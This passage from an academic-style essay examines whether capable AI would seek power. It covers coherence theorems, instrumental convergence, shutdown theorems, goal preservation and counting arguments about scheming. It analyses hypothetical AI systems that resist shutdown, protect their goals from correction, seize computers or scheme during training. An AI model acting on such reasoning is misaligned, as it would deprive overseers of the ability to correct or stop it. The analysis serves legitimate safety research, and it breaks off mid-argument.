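- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain if X is likely enough, and prefers Y if Z is likely enough.

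According to the coherence argument, an agent that violates these axioms is liable to end up worse off by its own standards, and a sufficiently advanced AI would not let that happen, so it would behave like an expected utility maximiser. Yudkowsky's original version, which Richard Ngo quotes on the blog Thinking Complete (2019), is more cautious. Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation should remove any violation that is easy enough for people to predict, so we shouldn't expect to foresee a particular violation in a very capable AI. The AI could still violate the axioms in ways that people can't spot.

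### What the cited theorems say

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that this argument needs a theorem nobody has proved, namely that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The "complete class theorem" is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity.

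Money-pump arguments could link having goals to maximising expected utility, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. Thornley concentrates on completeness, which rules out what he calls "preferential gaps". Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap.

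A money pump against such a person might start with an offer of the album in exchange for their egg and a dollar, followed by an offer to swap the album for the egg alone. They have no preference either way about each swap, so they might accept both swaps and lose a dollar, but their preferences don't require them to. They can follow the rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they would then refuse the egg alone. This is consistent with their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg alone to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for the other three axioms, but they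 assume completeness.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem too narrow and preferred a looser one from Yudkowsky, on which an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some matching kind of coherence. Another commenter thought that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible Dutch book arguments. The looser definition may justify the name "coherence theorem", but it doesn't show that capable agents will have complete preferences. The burden of proof is on defenders, because they want to derive a prediction from completeness.

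Their more substantial reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can still seek power. An AI might have no preference between proving a theorem and curing a disease, but if more computers would let it do both, it has a reason to get them. Thornley's objection matters more if the preferential gap concerns power itself. An AI with a preferential gap between running for one year and running for ten would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to stay on.

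### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the coherence argument, but for partly different reasons. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model an AI's behaviour, and thinks the argument fails at continuity instead. Suppose an AI regards infinite suffering as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, however small. This violates continuity and may look foolish, but the penny buys the AI a lower risk of infinite suffering, so nobody has trapped it into a guaranteed loss.

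Bales also doubts that a capable AI would avoid every form of exploitation. The argument that it would is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all work to make AI more competent, and that exploitable agents are less competent. But companies face strong competition too, and many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank projects X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences like those of the agent in the money pump. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the danger is small or voting has other advantages.

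Immunity to money pumps may be less useful than it seems. A flaw in an AI's preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can make the right offers. A perfect expected utility maximiser can still lose everything to a fraudster who gives it false information or an enemy with an army. Calculating expected utilities exactly over a detailed model of the world would also take an impossible amount of computation, and developers could put the effort of pursuing immunity into making the AI better at something else.

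An AI with circular preferences might even have a reason not to correct them in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has to drop one of these preferences to give the successor a consistent ranking. If it dropped the last one, the successor would prefer A to C and would pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would see as paying to be worse off.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure for competence will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations or where exploitation is a serious risk. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) likewise defends a tendency rather than a strict implication. Grace describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

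This weaker claim is plausible, and an approximate maximiser would be enough for the informal argument from convergence. But pressure towards coherence doesn't determine which goals a system ends up with. The agent in the money pump can become consistent by dropping any one of its three preferences, and it will rank A, B or C highest depending on which it drops. The pressure also doesn't ensure that a system's goals will concern the state of the world.

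### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this last objection in 2018. Even a proof that an AI will maximise expected utility would tell us nothing about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened to an agent so far and *a* an action it could take next. We can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it would not

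The agent gets the highest possible utility at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. If a random number generator controls a robot's motors, the robot twitches aimlessly. It is a perfect maximiser on this definition, but it has no reason to gather resources or protect itself. Even if it breaks down, it still maximises a utility function that favours breaking down at that moment.

The same method makes the victim of the money pump look rational. If the agent assigns a utility of 1 to each swap it makes, going round the circle is worth 3 and keeping A is worth 0. On this account, it has lost nothing it cares about, and the three units of money are what it paid for three swaps.

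AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Ngo also thinks Shah is broadly correct, though he considers the issue more complex than Shah suggests.

A defender of the coherence argument could require the utility function to depend only on the state of the world at a given time. If the agent values money, having A and 97 units is then worse than having A and 100, so the money pump is a real loss again. But this requirement rules out preferences about conduct, including ordinary ones such as caring whether someone kept a promise. It also assumes that the AI cares about states of the world, which is part of what the argument was supposed to show.

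*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity might provide that connection. No machine could store a separate desire for every possible world, or an arbitrary action for every possible history, so real systems must follow some shorter pattern. Pursuing a goal is one such pattern, but so is twitching at random, which requires a much simpler mechanism.

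The best reply to Shah is that strange utility functions rewarding circular trades are possible, but training for results would not produce them. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on results, a system that wastes effort going in circles will do badly, and training will tend to remove the habit, much as natural selection does in animals.

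This is a good reason to expect trained systems to be at least somewhat goal-directed. But it relies on facts about how developers train AI systems, which aren't part of the coherence theorems. Shah's objection allows for such arguments, and Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. The theorems describe how an agent with certain preferences should handle risk. To predict that an AI will seek power, a defender also has to explain why the AI would care about outcomes at all.

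### Why people might build such agents anyway

Developers may build AIs that pursue goals because people will pay for them. An AI that only answers questions leaves its user to do the work, while one that can carry out a complicated plan can replace a worker. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems for this reason, whether or not intelligence requires agency. A language model isn't very agentic on its own, but developers can make it more so by placing it inside a larger program. A user gives the program an objective in ordinary language, the model writes a plan, and the program carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

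Yudkowsky and Soares add that systems which behave as if they want things do better at hard tasks. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It doesn't need humanlike feelings to do this.

*The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, describes how such behaviour could develop gradually. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever without detecting the fault. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied digger wasps, which leave a captured cricket outside the burrow while they check inside. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket a few inches away 40 times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow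 again. A wasp from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. A beaver can probably do better still by noticing that one kind of twig breaks and looking for a different kind.

Planning helps because it works in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who memorises turns with one who learns the street map. In a town with 100 destinations, the first driver would need to learn 9,900 routes to get from any one to any other. The second can work out each route from the map, and find another way if a road is closed. A little planning is useful well before a system reaches human intelligence, so natural selection can favour it at each stage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to do the same.

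They are less certain how much of this a given task requires. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they allow that an AI with good intuitions about drugs might cure Alzheimer's disease without being especially persistent or strategic. Curing cancer seems to them more likely to need deep understanding, and curing ageing seems to need a dogged, goal-oriented system. Soares went further in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), claiming that an AI's ability to complete long tasks and its tendency to behave as if it wants things are more or less the same fact.

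These arguments give strong reason to expect that very capable AI systems will be able to plan and to persist when something goes wrong, but weaker reason to expect that they will have lasting goals of their own. A system that can find the best way to make paperclips can probably also find the best way to make staples, and may do whichever its user asks. It might also work persistently on a cure for Alzheimer's disease and then stop. The convergence argument requires an agent that stays committed to some outcome and considers everything that would help bring it about, including keeping its operators from interfering.

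### Does Stockfish want to win?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish to separate wanting from feeling. They write, in a passage quoted in a Lawfare review, that when the program defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win." They say that whether it really wants to win is "between you and your dictionary."

A critic replying to this passage in The Hinternet sees Yudkowsky and Soares as retreating from the prediction that AI will develop malign intentions to the position that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. The critic contends that much of their argument makes sense only if machines do awaken in some way, so whether an AI is conscious and really wants things should affect what we predict. *Computers Don't Want*, a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI intent on destroying humanity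 could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

The critics are right that "want" can suggest more than the evidence supports. We can predict that a person who wants to win a chess match will object if someone removes the board, but we can't predict this of Stockfish, however well it plays. Stockfish therefore shows that a system can plan many moves ahead without any of the motives that worry people about AI.

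But consciousness doesn't seem to make the difference. Suppose an unconscious program had a detailed model of the room, controlled a robot arm and chose whatever actions made a win most likely. It might well stop someone from removing the board. Stockfish doesn't, because its model contains only the chessboard and its options are only chess moves. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore set aside the question of feelings, but they still have to show that future systems will apply the same kind of search to the whole world. Their best argument is that a general-purpose AI needs a broad model of the world to do its work, and such a model would include off switches and the people who use them.

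### Many bounded services

In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could come to exceed human abilities in every field, without any single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Each would do a bounded job with limited time and resources. Such services could also develop new AI, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any system having the goal of improving itself.

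In Drexler's picture, an AI can be highly capable without having the kind of agency that instrumental convergence requires. A bridge-designing service would have little reason to seize power, since its goal would end when it delivered the design. People would choose the larger aims and decide which plans to carry out.

It is less clear that people would keep AI within these limits. Someone who has to approve every step will work more slowly than a competitor who lets an AI manage the whole project. If an AI's plans become too complicated to understand, the people who carry them out have little control. People who do understand a plan may see little reason not to let the AI carry it out. Someone could also connect many services into a system that pursues a long-term goal, even if none of the services does so on its own.

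These pressures favour AI systems that act on their own, but such systems can still have limited goals. A company might give an AI agent a project, a budget and a week to finish. The agent would plan and overcome obstacles more independently than Drexler's services, but it need not care what happens after the week ends. Commercial demand for agents is therefore better evidence that AI systems will plan capably than that they will have goals spanning centuries and galaxies.

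### Agency as a forecast

Instrumental convergence can't supply the agency premise. Being more rational would help with almost any goal, but a system has this reason to make itself a better maximiser only if it already has a goal and chooses means to it. Omohundro builds the assumption of a goal into his argument for self-improvement by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish something.

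The premise is a forecast about what people will build and what training will produce, so evidence can make it more or less likely. For example, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the newsletter Changing Lanes read about an experiment in which AI models graded the same work differently depending on the consequences they expected. The reviewer called this "not yet a goal" but came closer to accepting the argument because of it.

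The argument can rely on a forecast that AI systems will be agents without being circular, because someone who expects those systems to have good goals can accept the same forecast. But the practical case for agency makes the ignorance premise harder to defend. If companies build agents because customers want help with their projects, they also have a reason to build agents that pursue those projects and not others. They may fail, but a defender who uses commercial demand to predict that AI will have goals also has to consider that demand when estimating what the goals will be.

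## Goals about outcomes, goals about conduct and the preservation of goals

A capable, persistent agent may still have little use for power if power would barely help it achieve its goal. Convergence is strongest for open-ended goals, where there could always be more of what the agent wants and the agent cares about it no matter how far away or how far in the future it is. Calculating digits of pi forever is such a goal, unlike that of Gallow's AI, which wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible.

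### Short errands and modest targets

An agent with a short task has little reason to gather power, but the task also gives it no reason to avoid causing damage. David Lorell imagines someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person has no use for a fortune, but also wouldn't mind if the oven were a molten pile of metal ten minutes after the cake was done. An AI with a goal like this could do serious damage while pursuing it, but would have no reason to keep control afterwards.

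An AI that does short errands may also have a long-term goal. Suppose one AI wants only to finish today's errand, so its goal ends today, while another wants to complete as many errands as possible over its lifetime. Switching off the second AI next week would prevent it from completing any later errands. The two systems could behave identically until someone tried to switch them off between errands.

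An agent with a modest target can still have a tiny reason to seek more power. Suppose Bostrom's AI has made its 32 paperclips and there is a 99.9% chance that it has met its target. Seizing more computers for further checks would raise that chance to 99.99%. The attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if it fails, people will switch the AI off but leave the paperclips alone. On average, trying raises the AI's chance of having met its target by 0.1 × 0.0009, or 0.00009. An AI that cared about nothing else would try, because failure wouldn't lower that chance, but even a slight dislike of breaking into computers would stop it.

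The kind of power an agent wants also depends on its goals. Tarsney describes an agent that finds most outcomes about equally good and wants influence mainly over a few extreme ones. Another agent divides outcomes into good and bad halves, so it mostly wants to be sure of a good one and has little use for the power to pick the best.

### An aversion to taking control

An agent can also have preferences about its own conduct, such as an aversion to taking control of other people's affairs. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power.

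An invented model shows what this reply depends on. Let *b* be how much taking control would help an AI achieve its other goals. Let *c* be how much the AI likes taking control for its own sake, with negative values for dislike. The AI takes control if *b* + *c* > 0. The table assumes that *c* is normally distributed.

| Average attitude | Spread of attitudes (standard deviation) | Benefit *b* | Chance that the AI takes control |
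|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Neutral (0) | 1 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Averse (−0.2) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Averse (−0.2) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

The first two rows fit Tarsney's reply. Attraction and aversion are equally likely, so the benefit makes the AI more likely than not to take control, though only slightly if attitudes vary widely. In the third row, the AI is just as rational and the benefit is the same, but attitudes are no longer centred on zero, and the chance that the AI takes control falls to 7%. The reply therefore holds only if the ignorance premise does. If developers train an AI to leave control with people, and the training has any effect, aversion becomes more likely than attraction. Tarsney accepts that real AI systems could have values that predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

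The last row is less reassuring, because a benefit ten times as large almost always outweighs the same aversion. Thorstad's "rapid swamping" works the same way.

Even a strong aversion to takeovers may not prevent one if it doesn't concern the AI's own conduct. An AI that wants as few takeovers as possible has a goal about outcomes, and might seize control to stop two other systems from doing so. An AI that is averse to taking control itself wouldn't do this, but it might build another system to take control, unless its aversion covered that too.

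### Thornley's shutdown theorem

If an AI cares about what happens but not about its own conduct, its off switch is just another thing that affects what happens. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves what follows from this. He considers an agent that knows people may press a button to shut it down. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice changes only the probability that someone presses the button. The theorem assumes the following about the agent:

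- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves from one lottery to another that it likes equally well.
- It predicts what it would do after each action, and judges the action by the lottery that results.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

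Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

For example, suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to cause it.

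| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0 |
| Try to prevent pressing | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Try to cause pressing | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent would still rank prevention first if it valued staying on at only 4.01, because it loses nothing by interfering with the button in this example. The theorem does not require the agent to maximise expected utility, or even to have a preference between every two options, so Thornley's own objection to coherence arguments does not undermine it.

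Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to affect whether someone presses the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Suppose the agent in the table expects the button to matter ten steps from now, when preventing the press would improve its prospects by 2.4 before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would give up to about 2.2 today to prevent the press, but with a factor of 0.5 it would give up only about 0.002.

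Some goals give an agent a reason to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. If it knows its environment and acts optimally, it goes directly to that state. This agent is an exception to the convergent goal of self-preservation, but Thornley would not count it as a solution. He wants agents that do useful work until people press the shutdown button, and an agent that wants to be switched off might misbehave so that they press it.

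### What a request to shut down changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies with an example about his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something to eat and drops it when Thorstad asks. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but it also has a conditional preference to drop it if asked. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He therefore adds an earlier step at which people can make a request, which could change what the agent does in two ways.

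A request may change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −100 if it causes a catastrophe, and values shutdown at 0. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, continuing has an expected utility of 8.9. If it raises its estimate to 20% after an urgent request, the expected utility falls to −12, and it prefers to shut down. This response is compatible with all six of Thornley's assumptions, so the theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button. Thorstad connects this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI is uncertain what people want and learns about it from their behaviour.

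The agent may also have a preference about its own conduct, such as respecting people's wishes. It can then object to interfering with the button after a request even if everything else would turn out the same. Such an agent violates Thornley's sixth assumption, "Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation".

Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to be averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He writes that his dog doesn't always obey, "but he will not eat me," and argues that an agent could likewise sometimes fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them.

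Both of Thorstad's responses depend on what the agent values. An AI that cares only about paperclips might understand a warning about human extinction perfectly and still have no reason to stop, because it would learn nothing from the warning about the number of paperclips. Even an AI that feared a catastrophe might think it knew much more than the people asking it to stop. If it raised its estimate of the risk only from 1% to 2%, continuing would still be worth 7.8. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume agents are badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but asks them to state and defend that assumption. That is fair, because the theorem shows how an agent with certain preferences will act but not which preferences an AI will have. An argument that relies on convergence alone would have to derive those preferences from the ignorance premise.

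An agent could also escape the theorem by having no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who built on Thornley's proposals to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collected coins in a small grid, where moving onto a button changed how long the game lasted. Training rewarded them for choosing at random between a short game and a long one, and for collecting as many coins as they could in either. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

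Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers nine, an agent that always extends the game collects nine coins, while one that chooses at random collects five on average. This loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Whether it is acceptable depends on how strongly other agents would resist shutdown. But the experiment also shows that an agent can pursue a goal competently without a reason to prolong its own existence.

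### The timing problem

Agents that have reason to keep their final goals unchanged may resist correction as well as shutdown. Gallow found a bias towards preserving such goals even when desires are random. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the usual reasoning. If an AI that makes paperclips considers switching to thumbtacks, it needs a standard for deciding which goal is better, and its current standard is the number of paperclips.

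The AI could still switch goals in some circumstances. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the paperclip maker would serve its goal better by giving that goal up.

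In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent no longer has the goal and so is not failing to take the means to it.

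Consider an AI that makes 100 paperclips a day and wants to have made as many as possible by Tuesday night. At midnight on Monday, an update will make it want thumbtacks instead. It can cancel the update in the time it takes to make one paperclip, but it lets the update go ahead.

- **Monday.** The AI wants paperclips and makes 100.
- **Midnight.** The update replaces its goal.
- **Tuesday.** The AI makes 100 thumbtacks. It makes no paperclips, but it no longer wants any.

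If we look for a day on which the AI failed to achieve a goal it had on that day, we won't find one.

The obvious objection is that the AI chose badly on Monday by the goal it had then. It still wanted as many paperclips as possible by Tuesday night, and it knew that cancelling the update would lead to 199 paperclips and that doing nothing would lead to 100.

*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out a principle from the philosopher John Broome that supports this objection. Suppose someone intends an end and believes that it won't come about without a certain means, and that the means won't come about unless they intend it now. Rationality then requires them to intend the means. If the AI intends to make 199 paperclips by Tuesday night, cancelling the update is such a means, so the principle requires it to intend to cancel while it still has that end.

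Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They answer that an agent can be means-rational and still set itself up to fail at a goal it has now but will have lost by the time of the failure. They accept that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. They claim only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational.

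This answer has some support, because philosophers disagree about what rationality requires over time. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observes that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes held at the same moment, and that it is not immediately clear whether any requirements link different moments. Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that an agent must either intend the necessary means or stop intending the end. On this view, the AI could comply by giving up its goal on Monday.

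But the AI in the example did neither. It kept its goal until midnight and still let the update proceed. The objection concerns a conflict between the AI's goal and its choice on Monday, so the objection does not require a principle linking Monday to Tuesday.

The timing argument works better for some goals than for others. The table compares three standards by which the AI might judge the update.

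| Standard the AI uses on Monday | Cancel the update | Allow the update | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paperclips by Tuesday night | 199 | 100 | Cancelling |
| Output on each day, judged by that day's goal | 199 | 200 | Allowing |
| Days on which it fails at a goal it then has | 0 | 0 | Neither |

An AI that uses the second standard would welcome any update that made its goal easier to achieve. The third standard fits the timing argument best, and people have some goals of this kind. For example, someone who plans to swim tomorrow may want to do so only if they still feel like it. But a parent who wants their child to be safe next year wants this even if they no longer care by then.

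Arguments for goal preservation usually assume the first standard. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the argument that a system fixated on maximising a utility function will never choose an action that it expects to change that function. Except in cases like Häggström's kidnapping example, this follows if the system judges all later events by its present function. So goal preservation depends on an assumption about the form of an AI's goals, even if their content could be almost anything. Tarsney's theorems do not test this assumption, because his agents are certain that their goals will stay the same.

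The timing argument may also prove too much. If people destroy an AI, it has no goals afterwards, so it never fails at a goal it still has, and instrumental rationality would not require it to survive. Yet someone who wants to finish a novel by summer, but stops taking the medicine they need to live that long, seems to act against that goal now. The problem does not arise for money, because someone who wastes their savings will still want a house when the time comes to pay for it.

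If Southan and colleagues are right, defenders of the default claim lose one reason to expect that an AI would resist having its goals corrected, though an AI that wanted paperclips could still gather steel and computers until someone corrected it. If they are wrong, an AI has as much reason to protect a lasting concern for people as a lasting desire for paperclips, so whether goal preservation is dangerous depends on the AI's initial goals.

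## From most possible goals to the goals of trained systems

An AI that protects its goals will protect whichever ones it has, so how it acquired them matters. The ignorance premise treats them as a random draw from all possible goals. Without that premise or a replacement, a theorem showing that most possible goals favour seeking power doesn't support any prediction about a particular AI.

This is because "most" describes a count, while "probably" describes a probability. To get from one to the other, we have to know how likely training is to produce each goal:

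P(the AI's goal favours power) = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)

The probability that a trained AI's goal favours power depends on how many goals favour power and how likely training is, on average, to produce each one, compared with the same figures for all other goals. Suppose 1,000 goals favour power for every one that doesn't. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the probability is 99.9%. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce each goal that doesn't favour power as each goal that does, the probability is only about 9%, although the number of goals of each kind has not changed.

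### Listing the possibilities

The ignorance premise relies on the principle of indifference to set p₁ equal to p₂. Under this principle, we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how it can fail elsewhere. In this puzzle, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then picks a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

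- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2. The point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to be in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

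All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely, but they list different possibilities. The definition of a chord doesn't determine which list to use, so we would need to know how someone is going to draw the chord.

Goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose developers train an AI to help its users, and we want to know whether helping them is its final goal. If we list two possibilities, that it is or that it isn't, indifference gives a probability of 1/2. If we list 1,000 possible final goals, one of which is helping users, the probability is 1/1,000.

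One reader of the post replied that this is little comfort, because almost none of the many ways to spread probability over goals gives friendly goals a large share. The reader argued that, of the possible settings of an enormous neural network that would produce a superintelligence, only an extremely small fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution still produces intelligent animals with legs, because it doesn't pick sequences at random.

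The reader is right that the paradox alone does not justify even odds. If all sensible lists led to nearly the same answer, we could ignore the choice between them, and the post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence. But the answers about power vary a good deal. In the earlier off-switch example, adding a light with ten colours raised the share of goals that favoured shutdown from 25% to 77%.

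The share of goals that are safe also depends on what safety requires. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI can be fully aligned in his sense without sharing all of its designers' values. It might, for example, shut down or ask for guidance whenever it meets a situation they did not plan for. Such an AI would be counted as dangerous if the count compared "human values" with everything else.

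### The case of the network that learned to add

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in February 2024. It criticised an argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith had suggested that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one, so there would be "more" schemers for training to find.

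Belrose and Pope replied with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. They described a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function could get all 992 examples right while giving any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the other pairs. Almost every such function is useless on new problems. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but in practice such networks do well on new problems.

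Researchers have deliberately trained useless networks that get nearly all their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. These networks are often very similar to good ones, yet ordinary training avoids them. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, while similar bad networks scored below 53%.

This shows that training is not a random draw from everything that fits the data. Defenders of counting arguments mostly accepted that, but replied that we should count ways of building a function rather than functions. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long. If a function needs only 10 bits, the other 10 can be anything, so 1,024 programs compute it, while only one program computes a function that needs all 20. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions such as addition, and correctly predicts that networks will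 generalise.

The corrected count might still favour bad goals. One commenter on the essay argued that the simplest possible goal, perhaps making everything black, would be terrible for people. A sufficiently capable AI with this goal would still give the right answers in training, so its performance would not reveal the problem. Another commenter drew a different conclusion from an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the agent learned to run there and ignore the coin if it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels solved this. The agent learned to get the coin, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new levels.

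The first commenter accepted that agents trained on CoinRun are far too simple to scheme. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether an AI can scheme before training has given it good goals, and we can't learn that by counting possibilities. It is also unclear what counting adds once some possibilities have more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all the possible values for its probability of heads are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

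Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less, but their argument does not justify such a low figure. Networks can be trained to add, which is good evidence that training favours some functions over others, but we would need separate evidence that it favours harmless goals. They only briefly mentioned such evidence, including networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

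Belrose and Pope also questioned whether there is a list of goals to draw from. In a counting argument, an AI is an engine for achieving goals, with a slot that could hold any of them. They argue that it is usually more efficient to train a whole network for its task, which gives it habits suited to that task. Its "goal" is then only a convenient description of how it behaves. This seems less true of an AI that can carry out almost any instruction, since it has something like a slot, although its users fill that slot and don't choose instructions at random.

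### Permuted values and actual values

Thorstad raises a related objection to the power-seeking theorems, based on what he calls the "motivational inertness" of permutations. Turner and colleagues proved that most ways of shuffling an agent's values among outcomes would lead it to avoid shutdown. But an agent acts on the values it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less, it shuts down, even if it would have avoided shutdown had the 3 been assigned to another outcome.

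Thorstad suggests that the theorems are meant to show how lucky we would be to get an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown. If the agent could easily have had the same values assigned to different outcomes, in any arrangement, then anyone who trains many agents should expect most of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the other arrangements could easily have come about. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. Some people may have those swapped values, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't.

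Adding more crimes makes the difficulty clearer. Thorstad could also blackmail the old lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. The table shows how the count changes as crimes are added.

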